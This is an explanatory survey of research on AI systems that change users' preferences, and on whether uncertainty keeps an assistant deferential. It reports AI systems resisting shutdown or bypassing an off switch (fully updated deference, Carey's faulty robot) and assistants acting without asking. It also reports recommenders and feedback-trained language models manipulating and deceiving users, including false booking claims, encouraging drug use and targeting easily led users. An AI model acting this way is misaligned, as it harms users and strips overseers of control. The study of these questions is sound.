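Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In simulations, Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over ten steps. A third also planned ahead, but its reward included how well its choices matched users' initial and natural preferences.

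| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender drove users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable, and so easier to satisfy. The researchers had built the simulation so that doing this would increase the recommender's reward. The result shows that training produces this kind of influence when it increases reward, but not how often it would do so with real people.

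A system can exploit preferences without representing them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), the recommender saw only how users had responded to earlier articles, and their opinions were a hidden variable outside its model. It made 30 recommendations to each of five types of simulated user, choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Seeing an article from the other side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles later. With left-wing users, the trained recommender first inferred their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and this led them to click more on the left-wing articles it showed them afterwards. It exploited every type of user except the centrist.

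This simulation, too, contained the effect that the recommender exploited. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) shows how much such results depend on assumptions about users. In its model, people who always click end up with an opinion between their original one and the one the system recommends, while people who gradually use the system less return to their original opinion.

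Language models trained on user approval learn to influence users even in very short conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-tuned model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of one or two exchanges. Within a few rounds of training, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging drug use in users who wanted that encouragement.

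The test closest to changing θ involved simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly, so it learned to leave out the risks. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic. But they also found that when only 2% of users in simulated therapy conversations were easily led, a model could learn to recognise them from hints about their character, target them, and behave normally with everyone else.

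Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but subtler manipulation sometimes remained.

Newer simulators model users in more detail. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 users simulated by language models saw only action and horror films and came to rate those genres more highly, mainly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. Nobody had trained the recommender to exploit this effect. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommendation policies on simulated engagement that depends on the user's history. It attributes 48% of the simulator's errors to chance or to context unavailable to the simulator, and treats its predictions as a useful but imperfect stand-in for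 real users. A policy trained this way could learn forms of influence that work only on the simulator, or miss those that work on real users.

Evidence from real users shows that an assistant's influence can earn their approval, but not that training produced the influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the Claude chatbot for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by endorsing a persecution story or dictating messages to a partner. The most common severe kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the more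 distorting reply higher.

Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings may also reflect a real wish to defer. In about 50 conversations, users adopted false beliefs the chatbot endorsed, and appeared to act on them. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. Like influenced Bob, they would have counted as satisfied under the real-time and final objectives. In about 50 others, users sent messages the chatbot had written for them, and many regretted it immediately.

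### When change is the purpose

Someone who hires a tutor or a therapist usually wants to change. Suppose a student scores each reading lesson at 1 and no lesson at 0, then comes to enjoy reading after three lessons and scores later ones at 3. The constrained objective rules out the course because it changes the student, while the desirability test permits it because the student prefers it both before and after the change. If the student instead finds lessons a chore at first and scores them at −1, the desirability test rules out the course, no matter how grateful the student would later have been. Real-time reward still favors a ten-lesson course, since three lessons at −1 and seven at 3 total 18, but the same reasoning also favors turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

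Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has energy she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Diana's scores and transitions are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but no formula that uses only the scores and transitions can treat the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues agree that in principle the model should include whatever makes the cases different, but doubt that designers can elicit all of it in practice.

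Defenders of real-time reward can accept the result for Bob. They may say that if influenced Bob really gains 100 at every step, he is better off, and that our discomfort comes from doubting the numbers. This view is consistent, but it assumes that different selves' scores share a common scale and that gains to one self make up for losses to another. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, which may not hold for learned scores. Natural Bob could try to protect himself by reporting a larger loss, but influenced Bob could then report a larger gain, and neither would have a reason to stop.

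Alice's first request best supports the initial objective. She expected to be tempted and wanted her later self overruled, like people who give a friend their car keys before drinking. The case for the final objective is strongest when people learn something true that they could not have appreciated beforehand, as students often do. Both arguments depend on how the preference changed, such as through temptation or learning, and the formula does not include this information.

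Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think designers should judge the change itself. They point out that schools deliberately teach fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to change people's wish to smoke. They also cite research showing that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them, so even a careful interview may not find an untouched preference to protect. They think an AI system should ensure that a person's values develop coherently, from good information, without manipulation, and in a way the person endorses on reflection. These standards could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, but a designer would still have to define manipulation and reflection precisely enough for a planner to use.

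Carroll and colleagues suggest a helpful extension, in which a reward function can score changes of preference as well as events. Diana could then welcome becoming energetic while disliking the nudge, and Bob could object to becoming a conspiracy theorist whatever he thought of the videos. Alice's first request would count as a preference about which of her later preferences to obey. If θ is hidden, the assistant would have to infer these attitudes too, and people reveal them much less often than they reveal which drink they want.

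## Does continuing change keep the assistant deferential

When nobody can settle in advance which of a person's preferences an assistant should serve, it helps if the person can refuse its actions. Deference means letting the person's approval or refusal decide whether an action goes ahead. A designer could try to force an assistant to defer, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which an assistant that simply maximises expected reward would choose to defer.

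### The off-switch game

In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot's reward is whatever the person gets, and it can do one of three things:

- act at once, which earns U;
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either approves it, which earns U, or switches the robot off, which earns 0.

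A rational person approves whenever U is at least 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Compared with the better of its other two choices, the robot gains

Δ = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 )

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The result closely resembles Good's theorem about free information, because the person's decision reveals the sign of U.

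Neth illustrates the gain with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant doesn't know how much a traveller would like an expensive hotel, and considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the traveller approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings they approve are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range were −10 to 90 instead, booking at once would be worth 40 and asking 40.5, so an assistant that is confident of approval still asks but gains very little from it.

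The refusal has to depend on U, because if the switch were triggered at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off. A robot that is certain of U is willing to wait only for a perfectly rational person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

For a person who sometimes errs, they work out the case in which the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

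Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person approves, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's approval responds strongly to U. As the robot learns about a fixed preference, σ² shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term.

### When the robot has learned enough

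The off-switch game lasts one round. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a repeated version in which the person orders an action and the robot either obeys or does something else. θ is fixed, and the robot learns about it from the orders. They prove that the best robot always obeys only if the person never errs. If the person sometimes errs, the robot eventually obeys only the orders that are best for that person. In simulations, obedience fell as the robot learned, and its reward rose above that of a robot that always obeyed.

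This is reassuring only if the robot's model is right. When the model left out features that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient and did no lasting harm. A robot that treats a drifting preference as fixed probably makes the more dangerous error of omitting a relevant feature, because its model leaves out something that affects the person's orders.

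Milli and colleagues suggest a way to check the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed based on that estimate. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying.

Critics of the uncertainty approach call this difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an AI system is unsure which of three utility functions is right, and believes that people know. If the best outcome differs greatly between the three, letting people take over may be better than pursuing a compromise. But the system could stay switched on, watch people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function more effectively than they could. It can expect people to do well by the true function only if their behaviour is related to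 that function, in which case watching them reveals it. Once the system has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't give it a reason to defer either, because it would maximise the average of the remaining functions.

One reply is that if a system's starting beliefs include the true preference and it learns correctly, it will be right by the time it stops deferring. On this view, the problem comes from bad starting beliefs, not from updating them. Critics answer that people want an off switch for exactly the case where the starting beliefs are bad, and that a system with bad starting beliefs would consider refusing to switch off correct.

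A more moderate position is that uncertainty cannot replace a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given unlimited data, so it does not solve the problem for researchers who doubt that anyone can write such a procedure. Uncertainty may still be useful while the assistant still has much to learn, for instance if models of human behaviour improve as fast as AI does. Among other facts about people, an assistant might also learn that they want to be able to correct it.

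*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of the harm a bad model can do. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, which assigns the risky action a value of 2 + 52θ. This robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even if the order is to shut down. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ = 1, in which case the person loses 50 points. The expected loss from this case is 2.5 points, more than the person can ever gain from the game.

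If the designer hard-wires the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can average 0.9. The protection fails again if the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works. If the designer instead rewards the robot for shutting down, a large reward makes even a working robot shut itself down. If the reward only equals what the robot would otherwise have received, a trivial advantage is enough to make it bypass the button. Carey would prefer a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

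The faulty robot may be unsure about θ throughout, but it refuses to shut down because the risky action looks best to it for both values of θ. A robot has a reason to defer only if it is unsure which action is best, so a drifting θ would not have made this one defer.

### A preference that keeps moving

In an early online discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, one participant worried that a robot would eventually become too confident to respond to its off switch. The participant suggested having the robot model the person's utility as changing over time, though this might make learning too difficult. Since a robot can never finish learning a preference that keeps changing, it might always have a reason to defer.

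The tea-and-coffee assistant offers a simple test. Suppose coffee is the more likely preference, with probability p. The assistant can serve coffee at once, which is worth 2p − 1, or propose it and serve nothing if the user refuses. If the user's approvals and refusals are never mistaken, proposing is worth p, so deferring gains

p − (2p − 1) = 1 − p

This is the assistant's doubt, the probability it gives to being wrong. With a fixed preference, this doubt can shrink towards zero. With a switching rate of 0.1, drift keeps the belief in coffee below 0.872 before each gesture, so deferring always gains at least 0.128. (If the assistant learns from the error-free approvals too, it can start a morning 90% sure. The gain is then 0.1, the switching rate itself.)

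So far the suggestion works. But suppose the user's answers are only as reliable as their gestures, and are wrong with probability e = 0.2. Deferring is now worth

p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

If p is the assistant's probability that the user wants coffee and e is the user's error rate, serving coffee at once earns 2p − 1 and deferring earns p − e. The assistant should therefore defer only if its doubt, 1 − p, exceeds e. When p is at its ceiling, serving at once earns 0.743 and deferring earns 0.672, so the assistant doesn't ask. If it did ask and the user refused, it would still put the probability that the user wants coffee at 63%.

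The next table compares the choices after a long run of coffee gestures, when the assistant is as confident as drift allows.

| Switching rate | Doubt before a gesture | Serve at once | Defer to a user who never errs | Defer to a user who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.787 |
| 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.743 | 0.872 | 0.672 |
| 0.2 | 0.245 | 0.510 | 0.755 | 0.555 |
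| 0.4 | 0.432 | 0.136 | 0.568 | 0.368 |

Drift guarantees deference to the error-prone user only if the switching rate is above 0.16, which is about one change of mind per week. At lower rates, the assistant defers intermittently, asking when recent gestures have conflicted and no longer asking after a run of consistent ones.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in a different setting, where an agent is unsure which of two games it is playing and can ask a human what to do. In the simulations, when the agent's uncertainty is plotted against its belief that the human is irrational, the boundary of the region where it prefers to ask is almost a straight line.

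A designer could make the assistant defer more by having it assume a higher switching rate than the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this kind of remedy and found that making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value of its work. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. In the tea-and-coffee example, an assistant that wrongly assumed a rate of 0.2 would always defer, and would lose about 0.07 points on each morning when a correct filter would be at its ceiling.

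### Unequal stakes and misleading answers

The comparison of doubt with error rate assumes that a right drink gains as much as a wrong one loses. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about U, and let the person err at different rates for good and bad actions. If a good action gains g, a bad one loses l, and the error rate is e for both, their expected values imply that deferring beats acting when

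(1 − p)(1 − e) · l > p · e · g

The left side is the loss that correct refusals prevent, and the right side is the gain lost through mistaken refusals. If the wrong drink lost 1.7 points instead of 1, the assistant would defer to the error-prone user even at a belief of 0.872. Drift is therefore more likely to preserve deference where mistakes do serious harm, as long as the assistant's reward function includes that harm.

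The stakes can also give the assistant a reason not to defer. In the hotel example where a booking's value to the traveller ranges from −10 to 90, the traveller gains 45 on average from a booking they like and loses only 5 from one they don't. The traveller's answers can mislead the assistant because it mishears them or because the traveller lies, even to themselves. Neth calculates that if this happens more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

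Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. By Good's theorem, an assistant that hears the answer and then chooses for itself can't expect to lose by listening. But with an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel even after a refusal. The theorem doesn't cover an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, which might choose not to listen at all.

The off-switch game appealed to researchers partly because designers find it hard to write down the right reward function. Neth objects that, once answers can mislead, deference depends on the assistant's starting beliefs, which are presumably just as hard to get right. With drift, a designer must also get the switching rate right. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 and the assistant assumes 0.001. After a long run of coffee gestures, its doubt is 0.0013 when it should be about 0.13. With a penalty of just 0.01 for asking, it would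 then not ask even a user who never errs.

### Interruptions and old answers

In the original off-switch game, the assistant can ask the user without penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) credits Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results depend on this. If an interruption carries a penalty c, the tea-and-coffee assistant defers to a user who never errs only when its doubt exceeds c.

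If the preference is fixed, the assistant never needs to ask again after one reliable answer, but drift gives it a reason to keep asking. With a switching rate of 0.1 per night and no other evidence, the probability that an answer is out of date is 0.10 after one night and 0.18 after two. If an interruption lowers the score by 0.15, an assistant that considers only today's score will ask every second morning. This is probably the best case for the idea that continuing change keeps the assistant deferential, although the user still has no say on the mornings in between.

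But drift also makes approvals go out of date. Suppose the user approves Friday's coffee on Monday, four nights ahead. Even if the approval was correct at the time, the probability that they will still want coffee on Friday is only 0.70. If the assistant's belief on Monday is at the ceiling, asking that day about Friday's drink gains 0.053, while asking about Monday's gains 0.128. A user who gives standing permission for a whole month has much less control than one who approves each cup.

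The assistant may also be able to learn what the user wants without asking for approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. If there were others, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The tea-and-coffee assistant sees a gesture every morning, with no penalty. If its belief is at the ceiling and the user gestures towards coffee, its doubt falls from 0.128 to 0.036, and asking for approval is no longer worth the penalty of 0.05. Drift means the assistant keeps needing new evidence about the user, but it doesn't have to get that evidence by asking permission.

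### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has written is of a legacy or a modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

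| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best response is to approve only on version 2.0, and the pair's average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

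Permanent uncertainty would not change this. If the version were redrawn every day, the assistant could never learn it. But each day would repeat the same game, so the best assistant would still run legacy code without asking.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without losing reward if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. Only partly closing the information gap can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions, letting the person see the full version number instead of only its first digit raised the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant then asked about only one of its two types of code instead of both.

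An assistant with private knowledge may also fail to ask because it expects the person to misunderstand the question. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is giving way. Grabbing an item at high speed is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if the bracket is giving way. The operator cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so they expect the grab to be worth 49 and would allow it even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the operator would stop the grab.

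Tong also studies repeated rounds, in which accidents or earlier questions can teach the operator to take the robot's questions seriously, but the operator's preference stays the same throughout. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* lets the preference change every round, but its guarantees concern regret. Nobody appears to have published an off-switch game with a drifting preference through 2026, so the tea-and-coffee figures are only a worked example, and it is unknown how far they generalise.

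### Ending the drift instead

The suggestion also assumes that the assistant does not influence the drift. Under real-time reward, lasting persuasion with a penalty of 0.2 earns 9.8 over ten mornings, as in the ask-or-persuade example. An assistant that starts from even odds and instead proposes a drink each morning to a user who never errs earns 0.5 on the first morning and 0.9 on each of the other nine, or 8.6 in total. Doubt about the user's preference is therefore a reason for the assistant to stop that preference from changing, as well as a reason to defer.

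This motive disappears if the assistant can serve the other drink after a refusal and asking carries no penalty, because deferring then earns the full 10 points. It returns if each question carries a penalty of more than 0.02.

After persuading the user, the assistant could keep asking for approval, and the user would keep giving it. That approval would not protect the user, because the assistant would have shaped the preference behind it. If the user later refused, an assistant certain that the persuasion had worked would treat the refusal as a mistake.

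Some researchers therefore look for deference that doesn't depend on how unsure the assistant is. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves an impossibility result for agents that only maximise expected reward under their beliefs. The result covers any finite POMDP in which the agent can shut down, can replace its own reward with a larger constant, and receives positive reward in states that people consider catastrophic. A POMDP with a drifting preference can meet all these conditions. The paper's alternative is a ranked set of safety values.

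*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the person's wish to shut the robot down separately from their preferences about everything else, and requires that neither depend on the other. If a design met this requirement, a user could switch the assistant off even if they had always wanted coffee and still did.
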